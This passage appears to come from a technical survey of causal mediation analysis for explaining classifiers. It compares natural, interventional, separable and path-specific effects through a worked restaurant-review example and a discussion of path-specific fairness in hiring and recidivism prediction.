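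If the prediction depends on the concept and the mediator through a weighted sum, with no interaction, the formula gives the results that social scientists had used for decades. The direct effect is the concept's coefficient, and the indirect effect is the concept's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's coefficient.

Mittinty and Vansteelandt point out that the four assumptions cannot all hold if the concept affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. For example, poor service might spoil a diner's mood, which might then influence both her opinion of the food and the tone of her review. Measuring her mood does not solve this problem, which is part of the analysis of multiple mediators.

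An analyst who has not measured a common cause can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Ding and VanderWeele do this for genetic variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. An earlier analysis found that the variants multiply the risk of cancer by 1.72 directly and by only 1.03 through the number of cigarettes smoked. To explain away the direct effect, an unmeasured factor would have to be associated both with the cancer and, among people who smoke equally, with the variants. Both associations would have to exceed a ratio of 1.72, and the larger would have to exceed 2.83.

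### Why no experiment can test cross-world independence

The calculation of the 3.25 stars uses 4.5, the average rating after good service and good food, for diners who would have liked the food after poor service. Cross-world independence is the assumption that these diners are typical in how they would write after good service. This assumption can fail, as a small change to the example shows.

Suppose half of all diners are patient. After poor service, patient diners like the food and impatient ones do not. After good service, 80% of both groups like the food. When service and food are both good, patient diners write warmer reviews, which receive 4.9 stars, compared with 4.1 for impatient diners' reviews. All other ratings are the same as before.

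The average after good service and good food is still 4.5 stars, and the total effect is still 1.75. But the diners who would like the food after poor service are the patient ones, so the true value of E[Y(good, F(poor))] is 0.5 × 4.9 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.45 stars. The direct effect is therefore 1.2 stars instead of 1.0, and the indirect effect is 0.55 instead of 0.75. If the impatient diners wrote the warmer reviews, the direct effect would be 0.8 and the indirect effect 0.95.

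A researcher who could assign both the service and the opinion of the food by tossing coins would get the same results in all these versions, provided that in the original one patience affects the warmth of the reviews but not the opinion of the food. Where patience affects both, it changes what diners think of the food only after poor service and how they write only after good service. It therefore connects a diner's opinion after poor service with how she would write after good service, but each diner receives only one kind of service. A researcher who thought of measuring patience could include it in W and get the right answer, but no experiment on service and food would show that this was necessary.

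### The dispute over natural effects

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, note that critics find the assumption hard to verify and hard to justify from background knowledge. According to Ding and VanderWeele, Robins and Thomas Richardson observed in 2010 that randomising both the exposure and the mediator does not guarantee cross-world independence. *A First Course in Causal Inference* connects this with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific statements must be open to refutation. No observation could refute a non-trivial statement about Y(1, M(0)), so a strict follower of Popper would regard the analysis of natural effects as metaphysics. For ordinary counterfactuals, an experiment can refute claims about the average of Y(1) or of Y(0), even though nobody sees both for the same person.

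In *Mediation misgivings*, Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) also question the usefulness of natural effects and recommend controlled effects for public health. For example, women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and therefore have more mammograms, which find more breast cancers. A natural indirect effect would measure how much of the apparent risk comes from this extra screening. But no health service could give untreated women the mammograms that each would have had on the therapy, because nobody knows which those are. A health service can offer every woman a mammogram, and the controlled direct effect describes the result of that policy.

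In his 2014 article, which appeared ten days later, Pearl does not respond to them by name but defends the assumptions on both points. He concedes that they are untestable but argues that they do not differ substantially from the claims about missing common causes that researchers routinely make. In a structural causal model, cross-world independence follows if the background terms of the mediator and the outcome are independent. Patience violates this condition because it belongs to both background terms, and someone who knows about diners might well think of it.

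Pearl replies that natural effects are useful because some policies change how variables influence one another instead of setting their values. An employer who hides applicants' sex from the people who hire removes a direct effect, and a school reform that gives both sexes the same qualifications removes an indirect one. The 2001 paper also mentions a drug company that wants to know whether its drug would still work if a new version no longer caused headaches, and patients took only the aspirin they would have taken anyway. Naimi and colleagues answer that once someone specifies how to switch off the path, the switch is a new variable in a larger model, and the effect is a controlled direct effect with that variable held fixed. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit one of Pearl's thought experiments with leading Robins and Richardson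 to a new definition of direct effects in terms of interventions.

Pearl's comparison is persuasive for observational studies, where the researcher cannot test the ordinary assumptions about confounding either, and a list of possible common causes is the best available evidence for all four assumptions. It fails for experiments, because randomisation guarantees the other three assumptions but does nothing to ensure cross-world independence. A researcher could randomise everything in the patience example and still be wrong by 0.2 stars. Drawing each diner's opinion at random from the relevant distribution removes the need to assume cross-world independence, as Ding and VanderWeele note, but the result no longer concerns each diner's own opinion.

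The objection about policy matters less for explanations, because they are often meant to help people understand a classifier, not to guide interventions on diners. In the discussion *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, one contributor is frustrated that people stop at an "understanding" of which pathway matters more, but considers this almost harmless. It is more harmful if someone uses the explanation to decide whether a classifier is fair.

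### What querying the classifier settles

Robins and Greenland faced an obstacle because nobody can test the same patient twice, but a researcher can run a classifier on the same case as often as necessary, with any combination of concepts that an input can express.

The advantage is greatest when the classifier's inputs are the concepts themselves, as when a credit model takes age and employment from a table. Y(c, m) is then the model's output f(c, m). This is the same number for every case, and a constant is independent of everything, so cross-world independence and the two assumptions about common causes of the prediction hold automatically. If the table has other columns, the output also depends on those, but the researcher can see them and include them in W, provided that the concept does not influence them. The only remaining assumption is that the concept and the mediator are not confounded,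 which a randomised experiment can guarantee.

Suppose a researcher takes reviews by badly served diners and rewrites the passages about the waiter as praise. Each review already contains the diner's opinion of the food after poor service, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate it. The classifier's rating rises by 1.5 stars for the half who liked the food and by 0.5 for the rest. The average, 1.0 star, is the pure direct effect. If the researcher instead takes reviews by well-served diners and makes the waiter rude, the rating falls by an average of 1.3 stars, which is the total direct effect. The "logically incompatible states" that concern Naimi and colleagues are not an obstacle here, because a review can combine a charming waiter with the opinion of the food that a badly served diner formed. An image generator can produce similar combinations in photographs.

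This works only if the edited review is what the diner would have written. In the patience example, an editor who sees a patient diner's complaint about the waiter cannot know that she would have written an unusually warm review after a good evening. Researchers can't learn this by querying the classifier either, because queries only reveal exactly how it responds to a given text. If they only want to know how the classifier responds to the edited review, it doesn't matter whether the diner would have written it.

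The indirect effect depends on what a badly served diner would have thought of the food after good service, which no query can reveal either. If restaurants assigned service at random, they would learn the average response and therefore the total effect, 1.75 stars. Subtracting the direct effect of 1.0 star, measured from the rewritten reviews, would leave an indirect effect of 0.75 without assuming cross-world independence. If only 70% of diners liked the food after good service, instead of 80%, the total effect would be 1.5 stars and the indirect effect 0.5, while the direct effect would still be 1.0.

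Without such an experiment, the estimated indirect effect depends on what the researcher believes about restaurants. In the story about attentive owners, the natural indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is the whole 1.15 stars, even though the reviews and classifier can be the same as in the original example.

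## Interventional and separable effects: two alternatives to natural effects

Natural effects depend on how a diner would write after good service if she still had the opinion of the food that she would have formed after poor service, which nobody can observe. Statisticians have found two ways to avoid this. Interventional effects assign each diner an opinion of the food drawn at random from a suitable group of diners. Separable effects divide the service into two parts, one that changes her opinion and one that does not, without setting the opinion directly.

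### Drawing the mediator at random

Let G(c) be a random draw from the distribution that the mediator would have if an intervention set the concept to c. If a researcher has measured background characteristics W, the draw comes from cases with the same W. For a change from c to c′, the interventional direct and indirect effects are

IDE = E[Y(c′, G(c))] − E[Y(c, G(c))]

IIE = E[Y(c′, G(c′))] − E[Y(c′, G(c))].

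These are the formulas for the natural effects with G in place of M. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins published the most widely used version in 2014, though *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) traces the idea to work by Robins from 2003.

In the review example, a draw from the opinions of badly served diners is favourable half the time, and a draw from the opinions of well-served diners is favourable 80% of the time. The four averages are therefore the same as before, and the effects are still 1.0 star direct and 0.75 indirect. But an experiment could now measure the 3.25-star average, which previously required an untestable assumption. Restaurants would serve everyone well and toss a coin for each diner to decide whether she gets a dish she will like.

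The two families give different results when the diners whose opinions respond most to the service are not typical in how much their opinions affect the rating. For one diner, let D be the number of stars that a good opinion of the food adds after good service, and let ΔM be the change in her opinion (from 0 to 1, for example) when the service improves. Without any W,

NIE = E[D × ΔM] and IIE = E[D] × E[ΔM].

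The natural indirect effect is the average of D × ΔM, while the interventional one multiplies the average of D by the average of ΔM, so they differ by the covariance of D and ΔM. In the example with patient and impatient diners, a good opinion of the food adds 2.9 stars for patient diners and 2.1 for impatient ones (D). Good service lowers the share of patient diners who like the food by 20 percentage points and raises the share of impatient ones by 80 (ΔM). The natural indirect effect is 0.55 stars, and the interventional one is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 stars.

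If the researcher recorded patience and drew each opinion from equally patient diners, the interventional effect would also be 0.55. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, note that natural and interventional effects are close when the measured characteristics explain most of the relevant variation in the mediator. The definition of an interventional effect must therefore include a list of those characteristics. Two researchers who use different lists are estimating different quantities, even if neither makes a mistake.

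Interventional effects have a clear advantage when the concept changes a common cause of the mediator and the prediction, such as a diner's mood. Measuring mood is enough to determine them, though not the natural effects. With L for mood,

E[Y(c, G(c\*))] = Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | C = c, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | C = c) × P(M = m | C = c\*).

The formula combines the moods of diners who had service c with the opinions of diners who had service c\*. A random draw breaks the link between a diner's mood and her own opinion of the food, so even when c and c\* are the same, the result can differ from the average rating after that service. The direct and indirect effects then may not add up to the total effect.

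### Several mediators in an unknown order

Suppose service changes a diner's opinion of both the food and the atmosphere. Perhaps good food makes a room seem more pleasant, or a pleasant room makes the food taste better. Vansteelandt and Daniel define effects that researchers can use without knowing which is true. For the indirect effect through food, the service stays good and the opinion of the food changes from its distribution after poor service to its distribution after good service. The opinion of the atmosphere is drawn separately at random from its distribution after poor service.

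The calculation uses only how common each opinion is after good and after poor service, so it doesn't depend on which opinion influences the other. That affects only the interpretation. If the atmosphere influences opinions of the food, the effect through food includes the effect of service that passes through the atmosphere and then the food.

Drawing the two opinions separately loses any connection between them. Suppose half of the diners like the food and half like the atmosphere, whatever the service. After poor service, the two opinions are unrelated, so 25% of diners like both. After good service, everyone who likes one also likes the other, so 50% like both. If the classifier adds one star only when a review praises both, good service raises the average rating by 0.25 stars. But the indirect effects through food and through atmosphere are both zero, because neither opinion has become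 more common. Vansteelandt and Daniel add this 0.25-star remainder as a separate term so that the parts sum to the total effect.

They expected this term to be small in most applications, but it was large in their own study of 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England. Women in affluent areas were 2.8 percentage points more likely than others to survive the first year. The direct effect accounted for 1.3 points, age and stage of the cancer at diagnosis for 0.7, the choice of surgery for only 0.02, and the remainder for 0.7. An advanced cancer reduced the chance of major surgery much more among poorer women than among richer women, so the connection between the two mediators differed between the groups. Without the remainder, the results would have suggested that surgery hardly mattered.

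### An indirect effect when nothing is mediated

Miles proposes that any measure called an indirect effect should be zero when the exposure affects no individual's outcome by changing that individual's mediator. Natural indirect effects meet this requirement, but interventional ones can fail it.

Suppose half of all diners like the food after good service and dislike it after poor service, but never write about food, so their opinion of it doesn't affect their ratings. The other half write about the food but find it poor whatever the service, and their reviews would receive 2 more stars if they liked it. Service changes the opinion only for diners whose opinion doesn't affect their rating, so the natural indirect effect is zero for every diner.

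The interventional effect draws opinions from the whole population. Half of the diners like the food after good service, and none do after poor service. Replacing a draw from the badly served diners with one from the well-served diners gives each diner in the second half a 50% chance of 2 extra stars, or 1 star on average. It doesn't change the ratings of the first half, so the average over all diners is 0.5 stars. If good service also adds 1 star directly to every rating, the total effect is 1 star, but the interventional effects add up to 1.5. Explaining the classifier by saying that service adds half a star through food would be wrong for every review.

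A researcher who could tell the two halves apart could draw opinions within each half and get an indirect effect of zero. This solution fails in Miles's own counterexample, because there the exposure changes the variable that would identify the groups. Drawing mediator values within the observed levels of that variable still gives a false indirect effect. Drawing them within the levels it would have had under each exposure gives the natural indirect effect again, which the data do not determine. With a yes-or-no outcome, the false effect in Miles's counterexample can approach 25 percentage points in either direction.

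The interventional indirect effect can also have the wrong sign. Suppose that 10% of diners like the food only after good service and write about it, so that a good opinion adds 2 stars to their ratings. Another 45% like the food only after poor service, because attentive waiters raise their expectations, but they never write about food, so their opinion of it adds no stars. The remaining 45% never like the food, but a good opinion would add 2 stars to their ratings. The natural indirect effect is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 stars, and no individual diner's effect is negative. But good service lowers the share who like the food from 45% to 10%, and a good opinion adds 1.1 stars on average, so the interventional indirect effect is −0.35 × 1.1 = −0.385 stars.

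### Replies to Miles

VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had already answered this objection in 2017, in a passage Miles quotes. They argued that an interventional effect without a natural one would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the exposure would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles proves that assuming some overlap between the two groups ensures that the interventional effect is zero when nothing is mediated. However, the assumption does not ensure that the effect has the right sign, and the example with 10% of diners in both groups shows why.

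Complete separation is probably rare, but even a partial mismatch distorts the number, and such a mismatch is easy to imagine in reviews. An opinion of the food can affect a text classifier only if the diner writes about food. Diners with strong views on cooking may write about it at length but pay little attention to the waiter when judging a dish.

Vansteelandt and Daniel had described a similar case, in which tobacco smoke before birth causes wheezing only in children with a particular genotype. If a programme reduced smoking only among the mothers of children without that genotype, no child would benefit through reduced smoking, yet the interventional effect through smoking would not be zero. They treat the genotype as a second mediator, so that the remainder term corrects the error. This correction helps only readers who see the remainder, and only if the analyst has included the right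 second variable.

The main defence of interventional effects is that they describe possible policies, which answers the objection that Naimi and colleagues raised against natural effects. For example, a health service can offer mammograms at the same rate to women on hormone therapy and to other women. Miles agrees that this is useful, and interprets an estimate from HIV patients in Nigeria in the same way. If the estimate were exact, the risk of treatment failure on one drug combination would be 0.14 percentage points higher with that combination's pattern of adherence than with the pattern under another combination. Even then, the estimate would not show that adherence mediates the effect for any patient. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts the objection and proposes different effects to avoid the problem.

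The right effect for a classifier therefore depends on the question. An owner needs an interventional effect if they plan to improve the cooking until badly served diners like the food as often as well-served ones do. If the goal is to explain how service influenced the ratings, Miles's objection applies in full.

### Splitting the concept instead

Robins and Richardson proposed in 2010 to intervene on parts of the treatment, without intervening on the mediator. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) illustrates the idea with a cigarette, whose nicotine and other ingredients affect the smoker in different ways. A cigarette without nicotine would deliver only the other ingredients. Mats Stensrud and others later extended the approach to events, such as death, that prevent the outcome of interest.

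For service, one part is the service as the words of the review describe it, and the other is the service as it colours the diner's view of the food. In ordinary reviews, both parts are good or both are poor. Let Y(x, f) now stand for the prediction when the described service is x and the service that colours the view of the food is f. The separable effects are

SDE = E[Y(c′, c)] − E[Y(c, c)]

SIE = E[Y(c′, c′)] − E[Y(c′, c)].

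These formulas do not involve setting the diner's opinion. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) identifies this as a difference from conventional mediation effects. If the split works as intended, the rating in the review example is 3.25 stars with good service in the words and poor service in the colouring. The direct effect is again 1.0 star and the indirect effect 0.75.

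The split matters more in the example with patient diners. No experiment on service and food can reveal the true direct effect of 1.2 stars there, but an experiment that set the two parts of service separately would. Each diner would keep the opinion of the food that poor service gives her, and the average rating would be 3.45 stars instead of 3.25. In the example where nothing is mediated, changing only the colouring would change opinions that nobody writes about, so the separable indirect effect would correctly be zero.

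### Can the parts of service be separated?

A restaurant could try to separate them by timing. The waiter would be attentive throughout the meal but rude when bringing the bill, after the diner has judged the food. In her review, she would then describe poor service but give the opinion of the food that she formed while the service was good.

This works only if neither part has any effect along the other's path, a requirement called isolation. The rudeness must not worsen her memory of the dish before she writes. In the reverse experiment, poor service during the meal must affect the review only through her view of the food. But a diner who waited forty minutes for her soup will probably mention the wait as well as the cold soup.

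Medical researchers base such splits on different biological mechanisms. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) divides chemotherapy into a component that causes severe toxicity and one that affects survival in other ways, such as by killing cancer cells. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) divides an antibody treatment into its action against the virus and its action on the immune system.

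A treatment can have distinct parts and still not split in the required way. Andrews and Didelez consider walking speed as a mediator of the effect of knee surgery. The quality of the artificial knee and the quality of the surgeon are clearly separate, but both probably affect walking speed, so neither acts only through other routes. Mood causes the same difficulty in reviews. If service affects opinions of the food through mood, and mood also changes the tone of the review, no part of service acts through food alone. Training slides from ViCBiostat (2020), an Australian biostatistics centre, describe separability as "rarely justified".

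However, the parts need not be physical. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) allows other treatments to replace them, if further assumptions connect the new treatments to how the original one works. Its example replaces oestrogen therapy with testosterone or with drugs called LHRH antagonists. Rewriting the passage about the waiter is a similar substitute for better service. Half of the isolation requirement then holds automatically, because the edit cannot change the opinion of the food that the diner has already formed.

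Service is easiest to split when a program generates the reviews from a structural causal model. It appears once in the equation for food and once in the equation for the text, so the programmer can enter "poor" in one and "good" in the other. The code makes this separation possible, but that does not show whether service could be split the same way in real restaurants.

### When the three families agree

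Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, compare the three families mathematically. When the concept does not change any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, researchers estimate all three indirect effects with the same mediation formula. The formula gives 0.75 stars in the review example, and the assumptions determine what that number means:

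| Meaning of the 0.75 stars | Assumption needed besides no unmeasured common causes | Always zero when nothing is mediated? |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional effect | None | No |
| Separable effect, isolation on average | Neither part affects the other's path on average | No |
| Separable effect, isolation for each diner | Neither part affects the other's path for any diner | Yes |
| Natural effect | Cross-world independence | Yes |

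If isolation holds for each diner, the separable and natural effects are equal. An experiment that sets the two parts separately can test isolation only on average, and averages can hide opposite effects. Rudeness with the bill might make the food seem worse to some diners and, because of the contrast, better to others. If these effects cancelled out, the experiment would find no average change in opinions of the food, even though the described service had influenced both groups. Chen and Lin prove that isolation on average is too weak to guarantee a separable indirect effect of zero when nothing is mediated. The version that does guarantee it is as untestable as cross-world independence and, by their account, requires even stronger assumptions.

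They therefore regard the natural effect as the standard definition of an indirect effect, but advise analysts to interpret the formula's result as an interventional effect unless they have reason to believe the stronger assumptions. In explaining a classifier, "0.75 stars through food" then describes only the effect of shifting the mix of opinions. The researcher can take it to describe how service influenced the ratings if she can also argue that no trait like patience connects a diner's opinion after poor service with how that diner writes after good service.

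Interventional and natural effects can differ when the concept changes a common cause, as service changes mood. Miles had stated that they still agree in this case if the concept and the mediator do not interact. Chen and Lin give a counterexample, and show that under this assumption the natural indirect effect equals the total effect minus the controlled direct effect.

Separable effects then measure something different, because the researcher has to assign the common cause to one of the parts or give it a part of its own. Chen and Lin illustrate this with prenatal care, which may prevent premature birth by preventing pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Care also reduces smoking, which affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. They divide care into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia, and everything else. Using earlier estimates, they attribute a 0.7% reduction in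 the odds of premature birth to help with smoking, no significant effect to prevention of pre-eclampsia, and a 54.3% reduction to everything else. None of these figures is the whole effect through pre-eclampsia, because the effect of smoking through pre-eclampsia is counted under help with smoking.

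## Path-specific effects when there are several mediators

Prenatal care can prevent premature births by getting women at high risk of pre-eclampsia to take low-dose aspirin, which makes the condition less likely. This benefit passes through two mediators, the aspirin and the pre-eclampsia, so an analyst could count it under either. The same ambiguity arises with reviews when service affects two concepts and one of these affects the other. A path-specific effect avoids the ambiguity because it includes only the part of the total effect that passes along chosen causal paths.

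To see how the parts add up, let the concepts be scores instead of yes-or-no values, and add a third one, the ambiance of the restaurant. Good service makes the room seem more pleasant, and a pleasant room makes the food seem better. Service S rises from 0 to 1, and the other variables follow the equations

- A = 0.5S (ambiance)
- F = 0.2S + 0.4A (food)
- score = 1.0S + 0.6A + 1.5F (the predicted rating in stars).

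The background terms are left out because they are the same before and after the change. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows:

| Path | Calculation | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Service → score | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Service → ambiance → score | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Service → food → score | 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Service → ambiance → food → score | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5 | 0.30 |
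| Total effect | | 1.90 |

Two of these paths pass through ambiance and two pass through food, so the effect through each concept is 0.60 stars. Both figures are correct, but adding them to the direct effect gives 2.20 stars, 0.30 more than the total effect, because both figures include the last path.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) avoids the error by setting all the paths through one mediator against all the remaining paths. For food, the division is 0.60 stars against 1.30. An analyst who wants three parts can assign the shared path to ambiance, which gives 1.00 direct, 0.60 through ambiance and 0.30 through food alone. This requires knowing that ambiance influences food and not the other way round. (Interventional effects do without this knowledge but leave a remainder term.)

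### Old and new values on different arrows

Multiplying coefficients works only in linear models. Pearl gave a general definition in 2001. The chosen arrows carry the new values. On every other arrow, the variable at its start keeps the value it would have had without the change. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified model. For the path from service through ambiance and food to the score, the calculation is:

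- A = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because ambiance responds to the new service.
- F = 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, because food responds to the new ambiance but the old service.
- score = 1.0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, because only the food has changed as far as the classifier is concerned.

A single nested counterfactual covers every choice of paths in this example:

Y(s₁, A(s₂), F(s₃, A(s₄))).

Each s is the value of service along one path: s₁ along the direct path, s₂ through ambiance, s₃ through food, and s₄ through ambiance and then food. Changing all four from 0 to 1 gives the total effect.

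When concepts interact, the effect of one path depends on which other paths have already changed, just as the natural direct effect of service was 1.0 or 1.3 stars depending on the order. Four paths can change in 24 orders, and averaging over these orders leads to the Shapley values, which a later section discusses.

### The recanting witness

Ambiance appears twice in the nested counterfactual. If s₂ and s₄ differ, the same diner must hold two opinions of the room at once, one that she writes about and another that influences her view of the food. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another, like a witness who changes her story. They prove that no experiment can then determine the effect in general, even if researchers can set every variable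 in the model. The proof answered a question that Pearl had left open in 2001.

The recanting witness test needs only the causal graph. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen path passes through it to the outcome and another path from it to the outcome was not chosen. If there is no such variable, and no hidden cause affects two variables in the model, experiments can determine the effect along the chosen paths.

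In the restaurant example, ambiance is a recanting witness for either of the two ambiance paths taken alone. There is no recanting witness for the two together, for the direct path, or for the path through food alone. But ambiance is a recanting witness for the combined effect through food, because that effect includes the path through ambiance and food but leaves out the one from ambiance straight to the score. The same problem arose with the diner whose mood affected both her opinion of the food and her tone. Measuring her mood could not help, because the natural indirect effect through food requires her to be in two moods at once.

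Avin and colleagues give a medical example with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

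Linear models are an exception, which is why the table could give 0.30 stars for every indirect path. Without interactions, the average score depends only on the average of each opinion, not on which diners hold which combination of opinions.

A variation on the counterexample in their proof shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that diners either like the room or do not, that they like the food exactly when they like the room, and that the classifier adds one star only if a review praises both. A third of diners like the room after poor service and two thirds after good service, so the total effect is a third of a star. At least two populations fit these facts:

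- In the first, a third of diners always like the room, a third like it only after good service, and a third never do.
- In the second, two thirds like it only after good service, and a third like it only after poor service, perhaps because attentive waiters get on their nerves.

To calculate the effect along the path through ambiance and then food, we combine each diner's opinion of the room after poor service with the opinion she would have of the food if she saw the room as she does after good service. In the first population, a third of diners would praise both the room and the food, the same share as after poor service, so the effect along this path is zero. In the second, nobody would praise both, and the effect is minus a third of a star. No experiment can distinguish the populations, because each diner receives only one kind of service. The two paths through ambiance have a combined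 effect of plus a third of a star in both populations.

Researchers can still calculate limits on the effect. *PC-Fairness* (2019) sorts cases by how each variable would respond to its causes, much as diners are sorted in the two populations, and finds which mixtures agree with the data. Here the effect must lie between minus a third and zero. If good service never makes anyone like the room less, the second population is impossible and the effect is zero.

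Avin and colleagues also show that every effect that passes their test is equivalent to one defined by blocking only arrows that leave the concept. This links path-specific effects to the separable effects of the previous section. Three arrows leave service, so an experimenter could at best divide it into three parts: what the diner writes about the waiter (1.00 star), how the service affects her view of the room (0.60), and how it affects her view of the food without involving the room (0.30). No division of service could separate the two paths through ambiance, because both start with the same arrow.

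A fully specified concept model removes the obstacle. If its equations include the background terms, a program can calculate each diner's opinion of the room after each kind of service and use a different value in each equation, as it can with service itself. Effects along even the affected paths can therefore be computed in benchmarks like LIBERTy, which generate their texts from such a model. For real diners, the answer still depends on the choice of equations, since one set would produce the first population and another the second.

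### Fair and unfair routes to a decision

Path-specific effects have attracted most attention as a way to define discrimination. In 1996 an American appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl translates this into a natural direct effect. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) generalise it by defining discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along any path that we consider unacceptable. They argue that a construction firm should not base hiring directly on gender or on how many children an applicant has, but that it can reasonably use the result of a strength test, even though gender may affect that result.

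In an invented labour market, a classifier scores CVs. Women have on average half a year more education than men. They have two years less work experience than equally educated men, and each additional year of education reduces experience by a year. The classifier adds 4 points for each year of education and 2 for each year of experience, and it deducts 3 points if the name is a woman's.

| Path from gender to score | Calculation | Points for a woman |
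|---|---|---|
| Name | −3 | −3 |
| Education | 0.5 × 4 | +2 |
| Experience | −2 × 2 | −4 |
| Education, then experience | 0.5 × (−1) × 2 | −1 |
| Total effect | | −6 |

The CV does not state the applicant's gender, so the path through the name takes the place of a direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser interpret the well-known experiments with fictitious applicants in the same way. In those experiments, researchers sent out identical CVs under names typical of white or Black Americans, and the name stood in for race as a direct influence on the decision.

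Someone who objects only to the use of names would put the unfair effect at −3 points. Someone who also thinks it unfair that women lose experience to childcare might add the path through experience, for a total of −7. This is larger than the total effect of gender, because the path through education partly offsets the loss. If education added more to the score, men and women could receive the same average score while every woman still lost 3 points because of her name.

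A third person might accept that education counts but reject every path through experience, which gives −8 points. This view separates the two paths through education and makes education a recanting witness. We can calculate the −8 only because the example is linear. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, prevent such cases by requiring that anyone who accepts a mediator, and with it every path through that mediator, also accept each of its direct causes that gender affects. Accepting education alone meets this condition, but accepting experience alone does not, because education influences experience.

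*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) formally defines path-specific fairness. The definition requires that, among people who share a chosen set of characteristics, the average decision be the same as it would be if their group membership were changed along the unfair paths only. If all paths count as unfair and the set includes all characteristics, this becomes counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard that forbids any effect of group membership.

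### Removing the unfair part

Nabi and Shpitser train a classifier under the constraint that the unfair effect stays close to zero. A new applicant's experience still reflects the unfair world, so the classifier averages over the values that experience might have taken. Two applicants who differ only in experience therefore receive the same score.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), a preprint of work that Chiappa published in 2019, Chiappa and Gillam correct the mediator instead. They estimate the applicant's background terms and recalculate her record with gender set to "male" on the unfair arrows only. If the paths through name and experience are unfair, the classifier would score a woman with five years of experience as if she had seven, and one with ten years as if she had twelve. Both scores would rise by 7 points, so the difference between them would remain.

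Both methods have been tested on predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Both aimed to remove the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that these paths multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. When they reduced this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam's correction lowered accuracy from nearly 83% to about 80%, but after longer training it fell to 74%, no better than a classifier that ignores its inputs. Some loss is unavoidable because accuracy is measured against incomes that contain the unfair effect.

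Deleting the sensitive attribute is simpler but unreliable. In the census data, accuracy was 82% after the deletion, but Nabi and Shpitser point out that deletion doesn't remove an effect that passes through other variables. The hiring classifier, for example, never receives gender as an input, but gender can still affect its decisions through those variables.

### Who decides which paths are fair?

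Chiappa and Gillam write that the effect of gender on admission to Berkeley through the choice of department "is not unfair". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose objection was discussed under the controlled direct effect, deny that this choice can be separated from what it means to be a man or a woman. Mathematics cannot settle the disagreement. Nabi and Shpitser accept this and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue", since a fitness test may be fair in hiring builders but unfair in hiring accountants. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) suggests consulting policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public, which leaves open what to do when they disagree.

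A better reply is that other measures of fairness depend on the same judgement but leave it implicit. Requiring a total effect of zero means counting every path as unfair, and requiring a direct effect of zero means counting every mediator as acceptable. If an explanation lists the paths separately, readers can decide for themselves which are unfair and work out −3, −7 or −8 points from the same table. However, they have to trust a causal model with more arrows.

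Another objection is that a mediator may itself result from discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser use data on American defendants to predict who will reoffend, and assume for illustration that prior convictions are a fair basis for the prediction. Under that assumption, the direct effect of race multiplies the predicted odds by 1.3, and removing it lowers accuracy only from 67.8% to 66.4%. But if the police search Black people more often, they will also find more of Black people's offences. Prior convictions then carry the effect of biased policing into the prediction, yet a classifier with no direct effect of race would still be judged fair.

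Chiappa and Gillam's approach partly answers this by applying the judgement to arrows instead of variables. An employer can consider it fair to reward experience but unfair that women have had fewer chances to gain it. The arrow from gender to experience is then unfair, while the arrow from experience to the score is fair. This works less well if the gap has several causes. If half of the two missing years is due to employers who rejected women and half to free choices, no single arrow represents the unfair half. The analyst would need another variable, such as the number of unjustified rejections, and data on it.

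The purpose of the explanation also matters. The −4 points through experience come from multiplying two missing years, a fact about the labour market, by the classifier's 2 points per year. A company that sells the classifier can change only the points per year. It is still responsible for choosing to reward years of experience, especially if a work sample would predict performance equally well.

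Sometimes the data cannot determine the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the model until the effect can be calculated, which they call "redefining success". They prefer to measure the missing common cause, calculate bounds on the effect, or constrain the effect along a larger group of paths that includes the unfair ones. The last option is safe only if all the paths in the group work in the same direction. In the hiring example, a woman loses only 1 point through the name and education paths together, although she loses 3 through the name path alone.

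### Language models and images

Recent work on language models builds on a decomposition that Zhang and Bareinboim published in 2018. It divides the observed gap between two groups, C = c and C = c′, into three parts:

- direct: E[Y(c′, M(c)) − Y(c) | C = c]
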